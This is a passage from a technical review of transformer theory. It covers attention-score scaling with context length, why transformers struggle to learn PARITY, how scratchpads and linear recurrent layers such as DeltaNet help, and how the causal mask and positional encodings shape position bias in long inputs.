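A more general rule comes from Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. Let N(t) be the number of positions whose scores are within t of the highest, including the top position itself. If there are no ties for first place, the critical scale is the largest value of

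$$\frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

over all t > 0. If β grows more slowly than this, the difference between the two largest weights tends to zero. If it grows faster, the top position takes all the weight. Suppose that, among 1,000 positions, ten are 0.1 below the top and the other 989 are 5 below. The ten close rivals give log 11/0.1, or about 24, while the whole input gives only log 1,000/5, or about 1.4. A few close rivals can thus matter more than the length of the input.

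### Scaling in released models

Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model from 2023, multiplies its attention scores by log n divided by log 8,192 once the input length n exceeds its training length of 8,192 tokens. At 32,768 tokens the factor is about 1.15. YaRN, a method for extending the context of trained models, scales both queries and keys, which Chen and colleagues classify as (log n)² scaling. They classify SWAN-GPT, another long-context design, as log n scaling.

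Hayase and Karakida tested other powers of log n in Qwen-7B-Chat, which uses a power of 1, on books and mathematical papers. The model predicted text best with a power of about 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2 at 32,768. Their rule, applied to the attention scores alone, gave about 2.3 and 1.75. At 32,768 tokens, squaring Qwen's factor would raise it only from 1.15 to 1.33, so the different laws can require fairly similar adjustments at practical lengths.

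They also repeated the experiment that led Nakanishi to log n, in which a small model learns a separate factor for each context length up to 1,024. Log n raised to a power of about 0.4 to 0.5 fitted the learned factors better than log n itself. However, their fit, unlike Nakanishi's, did not include an added constant. Log n also rises only from 4.2 to 6.9 between 64 and 1,024 tokens, which is too narrow a range to distinguish the two curves with much confidence.

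## Why does training miss parity solutions that exist?

Transformers can learn PARITY on short strings of one fixed length, but attempts to train them on longer strings have failed repeatedly. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, which helps with FIRST, does not fix this. The main explanation is that solutions to PARITY are brittle, meaning that on long strings a tiny change to the parameters can turn a perfect model into one that does no better than guessing. Hahn and Rofin proved one version of this claim, and Kövér, Butoi and colleagues proved another in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026). Neither paper proves that gradient descent must fail.

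### The training record

Bhattamishra and co-authors found in 2020 that transformers have difficulty learning PARITY, and Hahn and Rofin cite several later studies with similar results, including one by Delétang and co-authors. The transformers that Li and Cotterell trained also did little better than guessing on strings longer than those in training.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) object in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* that Delétang and co-authors tested networks as functions from strings to strings, while the theory concerns recognisers, which only accept or reject strings. The difference matters little for PARITY because its output is a single bit. Butoi and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and causally masked transformers directly as recognisers on 18 languages. To keep the task from being too easy, they made half the candidate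 negative examples by editing a few symbols in strings that belong to the language. The transformers generalised perfectly to longer strings on fewer of the languages than the recurrent networks did. Kövér and colleagues cite the study as evidence that transformers fail to learn PARITY.

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with vectors of length 16, feedforward networks with 64 hidden units and layer normalisation with ε = 0.00001. They also tried many other settings, and none worked.

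Hahn and Rofin got transformers to learn PARITY under easier conditions. They trained a separate model for each length from 4 to 30, using learned positional encodings and random strings of that length. At length 25, for example, 39 runs succeeded. They discarded runs whose mean squared error stayed above 0.001, so we can't tell from their results how often training works. Kövér and colleagues trained models on 10,000 strings of length 100. Every model trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned the task perfectly, while those trained on PARITY failed.

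The evidence on sparse parities is mixed. A sparse parity is the parity of only m of the n bits, and the model has to discover which ones. Hahn and Rofin cite two studies in which transformers learned such tasks well. Kövér and colleagues tried m = 5, 10, 20 and 50 on strings of 100 bits, and report that the results resembled those for full PARITY. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 positions out of 100, so finding the right ones may be part of the difficulty. Full PARITY requires no such search, which suggests that something else makes full PARITY hard.

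### One parameter slightly off

To see why training might miss their hand-built solution, Chiang and Cholak took the version with layer normalisation and ε = 0 and varied the weight used to compute k/n, the fraction of 1s. At the correct value of 1, accuracy is perfect and the loss is zero. As the weight moves away from 1, the loss oscillates so rapidly that gradient descent would have difficulty recovering the solution even from a small perturbation.

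The oscillation follows from how the model works. It places a marker at position k and then checks whether that position is odd or even. If the weight is w instead of 1, the marker belongs at wk. When wk is not a whole number, the two nearest positions share the marker, and the nearer one decides the answer. The model therefore reports the parity of wk, rounded to the nearest whole number. Random strings of 1,000 bits usually have between 470 and 530 ones, which gives the following results:

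| w | Typical shift of the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.001 | About 0.5 | About 50% |
| 1.002 | About 1 | About 0% |
| 1.004 | About 2 | About 100% |
| 1.05 | 23 to 27 | About 50% |

Close to 1, all the strings shift together, so accuracy swings between perfect and zero. Farther from 1, different strings shift by different amounts, and accuracy settles near 50%. The loss there is almost flat on average, and its slope is not a useful guide to the solution.

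This calculation covers only one construction, and another solution might better tolerate small changes to its weights. Hahn and Rofin showed that, under their assumptions, no solution does so on long enough strings.

### Large parameters or strong rescaling

PARITY has a short description that combines two tasks transformers learn easily, MAJORITY and comparing positions, but transformers have trouble learning the combination. A string has an odd number of 1s exactly when most of its 1s pass this test: more than half of all the 1s are at or before the position of the 1 being tested. With three 1s, the second and third pass, so the number is odd. With two, only the second passes, which is not a majority. Hahn and Rofin conclude that the length of the shortest program may not predict what transformers learn. Average sensitivity is a better guide here. Each of the two nested majority votes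 has average sensitivity of order √n, while their combination has average sensitivity n.

Their first main result links sensitivity to how strongly layer normalisation enlarges small differences. For a string x, they take the largest enlargement at any position in each layer, add 1, and multiply the results over all L layers:

$$\text{Blowup}(x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \max_i \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{variance}_{\ell,i} + \varepsilon}}\right)$$

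If the smallest variance in a layer is 0.0001 and ε = 0, that layer contributes a factor of 101. Corollary 5 gives a lower bound on the average of the squared blowup over all strings of length n:

$$C \cdot \text{average of Blowup}(x)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n}\,\log n} - \frac{H}{n}$$

Here H is the number of heads, and C depends on the sizes of the parameters and the positional encodings. C can grow exponentially with the attention parameters above the first layer, so large parameters can make up for a small blowup.

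For PARITY, the first term on the right is √n/log n, which is about 2 at n = 100, 11 at n = 10,000 and 72 at n = 1,000,000. Longer strings therefore require larger parameters, stronger rescaling or both. For FIRST and MAJORITY, the right-hand side does not grow, so this bound does not imply the same requirement, although the older bound of order 1/n does. MAJORITY does require strong rescaling, by a factor that grows roughly like $n^{1/4}$, on strings where 0s and 1s are almost balanced, but such strings are too rare to affect the average much.

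### Why small changes destroy the solution

A strong blowup requires the variance to be close to zero, which happens only when the vector's entries are all nearly equal. Random changes to the parameters push the entries apart, which raises the variance and weakens the blowup, so the model loses the sensitivity it needs to compute parity.

To measure the damage, Hahn and Rofin change all the parameters (apart from positional encodings) in a random direction by a total distance ρ. They then average the squared change in the output over all strings of length n and all directions. Write $S_{\rho,n}$ for this quantity, which they call average direction sharpness. Theorem 6 applies if the vectors have length d > 12L and the output T stays between −1 and 1:

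$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\; \liminf_{n \to \infty}\; S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{average sensitivity of } T}{2n} \;-\; L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

The last term is negligible for wide vectors. "Lim inf" is the lowest level that a quantity keeps approaching as n grows. If the outputs are exactly −1 and 1, the factor of 2 disappears and the bound for PARITY is close to 1.

A sharpness of 1 means that the perturbed model has lost all its information about the answer. Pair each string with a neighbour that differs in one bit. The correct outputs are 1 and −1, but a model that has lost its sensitivity gives nearly the same value v to both. Its squared errors add up to

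$$(1-v)^2 + (-1-v)^2 = 2 + 2v^2$$

so they average at least 1. A model that always outputs 0 has the same average error.

We first fix a perturbation, however small, and then make the strings long enough for it to disrupt the model's output. The theorem gives no value for this length, and larger parameters can increase it. For any target whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than n, including FIRST and MAJORITY, the bound is zero or negative, so it places no restriction on the model.

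The theorem also explains why learning to solve PARITY on short strings rarely helps with long ones. Even if a solution works at every length, training would have to find it exactly, because a slight error that goes unnoticed at length 30 can still cause failure at some greater length.

### Why scaling by log n does not help

Scaling attention scores helps a head focus on one position, but PARITY depends on all of them. Hahn and Rofin prove that on nearly all random strings, the effects of all n bits on a first-layer head's attention weights add up to at most a constant times log n, however large the scores are. The weights can therefore depend strongly on a few bits but not on all of them.

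The proof covers only most strings because there are exceptions. One is a string of only 0s, if a head attends to 1s wherever they appear. Flipping any bit creates the only 1, and the head attends to it, so every bit matters. In a random string, many 1s already share the attention, so one more makes little difference.

Large scores in the first layer therefore leave C unchanged, and the theorem still applies. In later layers, scores that grow with log n would increase C, so the theorem does not rule out that scaling could help there.

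### Sharpness in trained models

Hahn and Rofin tested these predictions on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN (computing the average of the bits). They trained ten models for each task and length from 4 to 30, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the parameters and measured how much the outputs changed.

Sharpness rose steadily with string length for PARITY, but for the other three tasks it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. Among models trained on PARITY with different learning rates and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks parameters), those with smaller parameters had larger blowups, and longer strings required larger parameters or larger blowups. For the other tasks, this trade-off did not visibly depend on length.

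In the 39 successful runs at length 25, sharpness rises steeply just as the loss drops to zero, and blowup increases slightly but abruptly. Weight decay then shrinks the parameters while blowup grows exponentially, as Corollary 5 would suggest. Sharpness falls again but levels off well above zero, so training can reach steep minima at short lengths.

Another experiment tested whether transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions when several functions fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin assigned random answers to all 1,024 strings of ten bits, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and used it to label the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the original ones. New transformers trained on all 1,024 answers also had lower sharpness when they learned the completed functions rather than the originals. This suggests that training favours low sensitivity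 even when the target is not PARITY.

### How rare are suitable parameters?

Kövér and colleagues ask what share of all possible parameter settings computes a given function. They require the output to be at least ξ for accepted strings and at most −ξ for rejected ones, where the margin ξ is a positive number that stays the same at every string length.

If ε is above 0, as it is in practice, no parameter setting can do this for any non-constant function at all lengths. This is essentially Hahn's earlier limit on confidence. The limit applies to MAJORITY as well as PARITY, yet transformers learn MAJORITY easily at ordinary lengths, so it cannot explain why PARITY is harder to learn.

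They also limit how many functions a given design can compute with this margin at any one length. Two different functions disagree on some string, where their outputs must differ by at least 2ξ. Because outputs change smoothly with the parameters, the two parameter settings must also be some minimum distance apart, and a bounded space has room for only so many. With M parameters, the number of functions is at most

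$$\left(1 + \frac{K \cdot \text{diameter}}{\xi}\right)^M$$

where the diameter is that of the parameter space and K measures how fast outputs can change with the parameters. Suppose that the bracket equals 10 and M is 100. The model can then compute at most $10^{100}$ functions at any length, while there are already about $10^{154}$ yes-or-no functions of nine bits.

With ε = 0, layer normalisation can enlarge differences without limit, and suitable parameters can exist. Theorem 4.5 shows that they are exceptional. Choose the parameters uniformly at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large n, the resulting model has at least

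$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero. PARITY and FIRST have none, because some flip always changes the answer. The parameter settings that recognise either task at every length therefore have zero volume, like a line drawn on a plane. The same holds for sparse parities.

A small calculation shows why strong rescaling is so unlikely. Take vectors of length 64 and choose the entries of a feedforward network's final bias at random between −1 and 1. The probability that the resulting vector has a standard deviation below 0.05 is then at most

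$$\left(\sqrt{64} \cdot 0.05\right)^{63} \approx 10^{-25}$$

whatever the vector was before the bias. Kövér and colleagues let this threshold shrink slowly as n grows, and add up the probabilities over all layers and positions. For any given long string, the blowup is then almost certainly too small for one flip to move the output by 2ξ. The remaining probabilities are so small that their sum over all lengths is finite. By a standard result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the exceptions almost surely stop after some length.

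That length may be large. For a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B (32 layers and vectors of length 4,096), the theorem implies that about $n^{59}$ strings of $n$ bits have sensitivity zero. When $n$ is below about 535, this is more than the total number of strings, so the theorem cannot apply.

Transformers show the bias even before training. Kövér and colleagues randomly initialised 500 transformers in each of four ways and tested them on random strings of 100 bits, with a small ε above 0. The great majority of strings had a sensitivity of zero or close to it. Functions in general do not share this bias. A yes-or-no function chosen uniformly at random has on average only one string of sensitivity zero, and about 37% of such functions have none.

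### Why FIRST and MAJORITY are learnable anyway

The theorem excludes FIRST, yet every model that Kövér and colleagues trained on it at length 100 learned it perfectly. Both results can hold because the theorem concerns all sufficiently large lengths at once. There are finitely many strings of length 100, so a model that answers all of them correctly with some margin still does so after any small enough change to its parameters. The parameter settings that work at that length therefore occupy a nonzero volume. The volume of working settings can shrink to zero as the length n grows.

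Kövér and colleagues' proof implies that the parameters for MAJORITY have zero volume, at least if d − 1 is greater than 6L, although they conjecture that the volume is positive. Theorem 4.5 itself does not exclude MAJORITY, which has sensitivity zero on an enormous number of strings. But the proof shows that if we pick one string for each length in advance, almost every model has sensitivity zero on all of these strings beyond some length. Suppose we pick strings with equally many 0s and 1s. Flipping a 0 in any of them creates a majority of 1s, so almost every model makes mistakes on MAJORITY near a tie when the strings are long enough. The same argument excludes every function for which, at each length, there is a string where flipping one symbol changes the output.

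So zero volume cannot explain why transformers learn MAJORITY but not PARITY. A better explanation is how many strings a model misclassifies after a small error in its weights. Suppose the weight that computes the fraction of 1s is too large by 0.02%, and the inputs are random strings of 10,000 bits. A model that compares this fraction with ½ then misclassifies only the strings with exactly 5,000 ones, which are 0.8% of them. With the same error, Chiang and Cholak's model for PARITY gets nearly every string wrong. This agrees with Hahn and Rofin, whose measure of sharpness averages over strings.

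The four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues computes PARITY with a margin that does not shrink. This is consistent with both papers because the construction has no layer normalisation and its positional encodings grow without limit. Hahn and Rofin's theorem requires C to stay bounded, which excludes such encodings. Kövér and colleagues do not state this restriction, but their proofs require it. If the encodings contained ln i, the output position could multiply its score for the first bit by log n, and FIRST could keep a fixed margin even with ε above 0.

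The four-layer solution can be hard to find even though its margin is constant. Its last attention step compares 1/k with 1/i to locate position k. If the string has 100 ones, an error of 0.005% in one coefficient is enough to move attention to the wrong position.

### Parameter volume and gradient descent

Kövér and colleagues describe PARITY and FIRST as "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, but their proof is about randomly chosen parameters. Gradient descent does not sample parameters at random, and it can reach sets of zero volume. For example, gradient descent on (w − 1)² with a step size of ½ moves from any starting point to exactly w = 1 in one step, even though a single point has zero volume.

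Kövér and colleagues give two reasons to expect that volume still matters. Bayesian learning reweights randomly chosen parameters according to how well they fit the data, and no reweighting can give positive probability to a set of zero volume. Other researchers have linked the generalisation of trained networks to the volume of parameters consistent with the target. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference, but their experiments show that the bias towards low sensitivity persists after training. This makes the link plausible but does not prove it.

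Hahn and Rofin are more cautious, and list as a limitation that their theorem describes the loss landscape, not the training process. If gradient descent tends to settle in flat regions, as some research suggests, it will tend to miss sharp solutions. The theorem also covers only models without a causal mask, so it does not directly apply to text-generating models or to the masked transformers in Butoi and colleagues' experiments.

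Sensitivity does not explain every failure to learn, either. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) studied a task in which several paths leave one starting point, and the model must name the first step of the path that leads to a given endpoint. Models trained in the standard way do no better than guessing. Frydenlund found little support for an earlier conjecture that they fail because the answer depends on a single token. During training, the model sees the correct earlier steps and learns only to look up the next one. Hiding some of those steps made the task learnable, though success declined on larger graphs.

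Proving what training will do requires tracking how the parameters change, which usually means studying a much simpler model. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) analyses a transformer with one layer, one head and no skip connections. Its feedforward step is fixed in advance, so training only has to find which positions to combine. The model also writes out intermediate results, so it does not have to compute the whole parity in a single pass.

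## Do intermediate steps or recurrent layers remove the limit?

A transformer that writes out intermediate results can compute PARITY without the brittle solutions that a single pass requires, but in the hard-attention model the number of steps must grow with the input length. Some recurrent layers need no written steps because they update a running parity with each symbol.

On the string 101101, the model writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, with 1 for odd:

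| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Last answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new answer is 1 if exactly one of the two entries above it is 1. The final 0 is correct, since the string has four 1s. The scratchpad gives the transformer the running state of a two-state automaton.

### Two bits at a time

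Hahn and Rofin proved (Theorem 7) that when a transformer simulates a finite automaton with a scratchpad, the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant that does not depend on the input length. This is because the next state depends only on the previous state and the next symbol. For PARITY these are two bits, so each step has sensitivity 2.

In the theorem, the input includes the answers already written. Flipping bit 2 of the string still changes every later answer, but it now does so through the written answers, with each changed answer changing the next.

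When sensitivity is this low, Hahn and Rofin's lower bound on sharpness no longer rules out flat solutions. They trained a two-layer encoder–decoder transformer with vectors of length 32 to write the prefix parities. Sharpness stayed low even at lengths near 300 and showed no clear increase with length. Without a scratchpad, it rose steadily between lengths 4 and 30. The models without a scratchpad had longer vectors, so the trends are easier to compare than the absolute values.

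Sensitivity also explains why a scratchpad helps with PARITY. The scratchpad's extra expressive power doesn't explain this, because constant-depth circuits with majority gates can already compute PARITY.

### Learning from supervised steps

Low sensitivity removes one obstacle to training but does not guarantee success. Most proofs that training succeeds concern a different task, computing the parity of k hidden bits out of d. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki first show why this task is hard to learn without intermediate labels. There are exponentially many possible subsets of bits, and the average gradient is nearly the same for all of them, so tiny errors in the gradient can hide which subset is correct.

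The model then receives labels for intermediate results, which form a tree. For eight hidden bits, it computes the parities of four pairs, then of two groups of four, then of all eight. If the bits are written as 1 and −1, the parity of two bits is their product. The model computes this product by averaging the two entries and applying a fixed function. Equal bits average to 1 or −1, which the function maps to 1, and different bits average to 0, which it maps to −1.

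Under teacher forcing, where the model sees the correct earlier results during training instead of its own, a single gradient update on somewhat more than d² samples can find the right two positions for every step. The gradient compares the correct result of a step with the products of pairs of earlier entries. The right pair's product matches the result on every sample, so 10,000 samples contribute a total of 10,000, while for a wrong pair the matches and mismatches mostly cancel and leave a total on the order of 100.

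Without teacher forcing, an early mistake spoils every result that depends on it. Kim and Suzuki prove that log₂ k updates are still enough, but their proof requires rounding the weights and adding a filter that blocks each level of the tree until the level below gives useful output. The loss still includes the correct label for every step. In an experiment with 32 hidden bits out of 64, the models with teacher forcing or the filter learned the task. A model trained only on the final answer did no better than chance. A model that generated its own steps without the filter got better at the steps, but its final answer never improved.

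Rewarding only the final answer gives much weaker guidance, because a model that picks a wrong bit at some step still gets the right final answer half the time (*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training*, 2025).

Amiri and colleagues caution that these proofs do not explain why intermediate steps help on full PARITY, which is computed over the whole string rather than a hidden subset. However, *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with teacher-forced steps trains a one-layer transformer to compute full PARITY.

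Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, also study full PARITY, but for an idealised learner that fits the data while keeping its parameters and sharpness small. Their upper bound on the error grows linearly with the input length if the model writes intermediate steps, and exponentially without them. The exponential bound does not show that the error itself grows exponentially, and the linear rate ignores length-dependent terms in the bound's exponent. In their experiments without steps, the hardest functions that the models learned were sums of parities of five bits each.

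### How many steps are necessary?

Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer needs a number of steps at least proportional to n to compute PARITY, whatever symbols it writes. They start from the earlier result that, after one fixes a small share of the input, every vector at the input positions depends on at most c bits. They then go through the written symbols in order:

1. The position that produces the next symbol starts from a constant vector, because the previous symbol is already constant. (For the first symbol, one fixes the few bits that determine the vectors at the last input position.)
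2. For each head, they find the position that could reach the highest score. If it belongs to the input, they fix the bits that determine its vector, at most c of them, so that it does reach that score. The head then reads this position on every remaining string.
3. Once they have done this for all H heads in each of the L layers, the next symbol is constant too.

Each written symbol therefore uses up at most cHL bits. If the number of symbols grows more slowly than n, some bits are still free once the whole scratchpad, including the answer, is constant. Flipping one of these bits changes the correct answer but not the model's, so the model must be wrong on some string. For example, with one layer, one head, c = 601 and 900,000 free bits, the model must write at least 1,498 symbols.

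Writing the parity of every prefix takes n symbols, which matches this bound up to a constant factor. For any language that a finite automaton can recognise, hard attention needs either no intermediate steps or a number that grows linearly with the input length.

Filler symbols such as dots help far less because they carry no intermediate results. The model in effect computes the answer in one pass over a longer string. Hard attention can only compute functions in AC⁰, whose average sensitivity grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the string's length. PARITY has average sensitivity n, so the number of dots must grow faster than any polynomial in n. About 2ⁿ dots are enough, or about a million for 20 bits, because each dot can check the input against one possible string and a final position can look up the answer for the string that matches.

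Amiri and colleagues also trained two-layer soft-attention transformers on strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when they wrote every prefix parity, and also when they wrote only about every third one, so that each step had to combine three new bits with the last answer. Dots did not extend the lengths the models could learn. Each model trained on a single input length, so the experiment does not test generalisation to longer strings.

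Soft attention with unlimited precision can compute PARITY in a single pass, so the lower bound does not apply to it. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model could learn to solve such sensitive tasks with a scratchpad that grows more slowly than the input.

### Sharing, absorbing and summarising steps

Several models can divide the string among themselves. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that the total number of steps must still grow linearly with the string's length n, but with w models the longest chain of steps is of order n/w + log w. For 1,024 bits and 32 models, that is about 32 + 5 = 37 steps, up to a constant factor, instead of 1,024.

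Training can also move the steps into a model's layers. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first show the model every intermediate result in the tree, then replace the results with zeros, one level at a time. They prove that a model with log₂ k layers (ten for k = 1,024) can learn the parity of k hidden bits this way and then answer in a single pass. This does not contradict the limits for a fixed number of layers, because the depth grows with k. The proof relies on a customised design with gates between layers, a special mask and rounded weights. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified one-layer model with linear attention, which omits the softmax.

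Growing depth also helps models that round their numbers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) studies soft attention with rounded activations and attention weights, in models whose depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length. For any regular language, including PARITY, and any maximum length, such a model can recognise the language without writing intermediate steps. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

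If these models write intermediate steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, up to a chosen time limit. Ordinarily, the context grows with the running time. If the model instead ends each segment of steps with a summary and continues from that summary alone, the context grows only with the memory the computation uses.

Summaries help with long computations that need little memory, but not much with PARITY. Brösamle and Eckstein count the input as part of the memory, so their bound on the context is never below the input length n, and the number of written symbols still grows in proportion to n. In their Sudoku experiments, small models with summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while same-sized models without them failed beyond a certain context length. Larger models handled long contexts better, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers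 made almost no difference.

### What remains hard with a scratchpad

The model still has to find the right bit at each step. The last answer is the most recent symbol, but if the scratchpad directly follows an input of n bits, the next bit is n − 1 places before that answer, which is 99 places for 100 bits and 999 for 1,000. A model that has learned to look back a fixed distance will therefore fail at other lengths, and an attention head that finds the right position must score it further above the others as the input grows.

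Mistakes also accumulate because each step depends on the one before it, even though low sensitivity makes the individual steps easier to learn. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all of the first 1,000 steps are right. The final answer is right more often, about 57% of the time, because an even number of mistakes cancels out.

Long scratchpads are also slow. Amiri and colleagues note that if the model stores its earlier keys and values, writing n symbols takes work of order n², the same order as attention over the input alone. But the model must write the symbols one at a time, whereas it can read the input in parallel.

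### Recurrent layers that carry parity

A linear recurrent layer reads the input from left to right and updates a state. If the state is a single number h, the update has the form

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the current symbol. For PARITY, one can start with h = 1, multiply by −1 at every 1, and leave h alone at every 0. On 101101 the state is −1, −1, 1, −1, −1 and finally 1, which means "even".

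The factor $a$ has to be negative because the parity alternates on a string of only 1s, and the state has to alternate with it. If $a$ is positive, the state only moves in one direction. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, for example, it goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. At finite precision it eventually stops changing, and from then on it is the same for odd and even numbers of 1s.

When the state is a vector, $a$ becomes a matrix. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or flips particular directions, play the same role. Steifer reports that Grazzi and co-authors proved that linear recurrent networks with finite precision cannot compute PARITY if all these eigenvalues are positive. They also showed that counting modulo three requires matrices that are not triangular. A change of sign repeats every two steps, so it can track parity, but counting modulo three needs a cycle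 of three steps, such as a rotation by 120 degrees.

DeltaNet, a linear recurrent layer used in some recent language models, multiplies its state by

$$I - \beta\,k k^{\top}$$

where k is a key of length 1. This matrix has the eigenvalue 1 − β in the direction of k and 1 in all other directions. In the gated version that Steifer analyses, β stays between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative. Allowing β to reach 2 would make an eigenvalue of −1 possible. Steifer instead writes every bit twice, a technical trick that lets the existing layer keep track of parity.

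### What a hybrid model saves

Qwen3-Next, an open language model, alternates runs of DeltaNet layers with attention layers. To show how combining the two can help, Steifer defines a task that requires both tracking and retrieval. The model reads a string of bits and then a position j, and must combine bit j with the parity of the whole string. The parity of 101101 is 0, so the answer is 1 for position 3 and 0 for position 2.

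A hybrid with one DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can do this at fixed precision without a scratchpad. The DeltaNet layer tracks the parity, the first attention layer finds the requested position, and the second reads the bit there. The vectors must grow with the logarithm of the input length. This is an expressivity result and does not establish that training would find the solution.

A transformer with only attention layers, at fixed depth and precision, needs a scratchpad that grows at least as fast as some power of the input length. That power may be well below 1, so the proven saving is smaller than the linear bound for hard attention might suggest.

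DeltaNet layers alone fail for a different reason. They process the string before the question that determines which position matters, so their state has to preserve the answer for every position. Strings of n bits produce at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ different lists of answers, so the state needs at least n − 1 bits. Writing more steps after the question does not help, because a purely recurrent model cannot reread the string.

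## Do language models lose single or distant tokens in long inputs?

The best language models can usually find a single fact in an input of half a million tokens, but they do much worse when the answer depends on many tokens at once. Three easily confused effects could affect how easily a model uses a token. Dilution lowers a token's attention weight as the input gets longer. Decay with distance lowers its influence as more text separates it from the answer. The causal mask gives early tokens extra influence, because each position can read earlier tokens but not later ones.

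Moving text around in a prompt cannot fully separate these effects. The tokens before and after a given token add up to the length of the input, so every change to one of these three quantities also changes another. Adding text before the token, for example, makes the input longer and also moves the token away from the start. Evidence from inside the network is more specific:

| Effect | Evidence inside the network | Evidence from behaviour |
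|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The token's score stays the same but its weight falls | Extra text hurts on either side of the token |
| Decay with distance | The score itself falls | Extra text hurts mainly when it comes after the token |
| Bias from the causal mask | Early tokens have more influence even before training, but not without the mask | At a fixed length, early tokens work better than middle ones |

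### Does influence fall with distance?

*Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains that rotary positional encodings, which many language models use, do not guarantee a lower attention score for every more distant token. Their rotations make the score depend on position only through the distance r between two tokens. For a rotation of frequency θ, the positional part of the score consists of cos(θr) and sin(θr), which rise and fall as r grows. With θ = 1, the cosine is −0.99 at a distance of 3 but 0.96 at a distance of 6. A mixture of many frequencies can still produce a downward trend, and researchers often credit rotary encodings with making attention fade with distance.

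*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) also disputes that rotary encodings are useful because they make attention fade with distance. It finds that the language model Gemma 7B mostly uses the low frequencies, which change little between nearby positions, and uses the highest frequencies for heads that attend by position.

Other encodings do build in decay. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from every score. A model can also learn during training to give more weight to recent text, because recent words are often the most useful for predicting the next one. If a rotary model neglects distant tokens, its training may therefore explain this better than its encoding.

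Distances beyond those in training cause a separate problem. With common settings (a base of 10,000 and 128-dimensional heads), the slowest rotation takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a cycle. Training on 4,096 tokens covers less than a tenth of that cycle, so longer inputs produce angles that did not occur in training. The resulting errors can look like dilution or decay, although neither caused them.

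### How the causal mask favours early tokens

In a simple example, a two-layer model receives four tokens, and each position takes a plain average of every position the mask allows it to attend to.

1. After the first layer, position 1 holds only token 1. Position 2 holds equal parts of tokens 1 and 2, position 3 holds a third of each of the first three tokens, and position 4 holds a quarter of each token.
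2. In the second layer, position 4 averages these four results. Token 1 is in all of them, but token 4 is only in the last.
3. Token 1 therefore has a share of ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼), or 0.52, in the output. Token 4 has a share of ¼ × ¼, or 0.06.
4. Now suppose that each layer also has a skip connection, so that a position keeps half of its old vector and takes the other half from the average. This raises the share of token 4, which already stands at the output position.

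| Share in the output | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers with skip connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The last row is U-shaped, with the lowest shares in the middle, although this model has learned nothing and has no positional encoding.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for long inputs without skip connections. If a token stands a fraction x of the way through the input and the model has H layers, its share compared with an even split is

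$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With two layers of plain averaging, a token 1% of the way into the input has 4.6 times an even share of the influence, and a token in the middle has 0.69 times. With ten layers, the middle token has only about a ten-millionth of an even share. Real models have dozens of layers and can still use the middle of a text, so plain averaging greatly exaggerates the bias.

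Skip connections, positional encodings and selective attention all counteract the preference for early positions. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds, in theory and experiments, that deeper layers amplify this preference, while encodings that favour nearby tokens partly offset it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes skip connections, and its predictions closely match the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average error is about 85% smaller than when the theory leaves out skip connections or gives them a fixed strength. This is good evidence that the architecture contributes to position bias, but it does not show how much of the bias comes from the architecture alone, because the method uses the attention weights of trained models.

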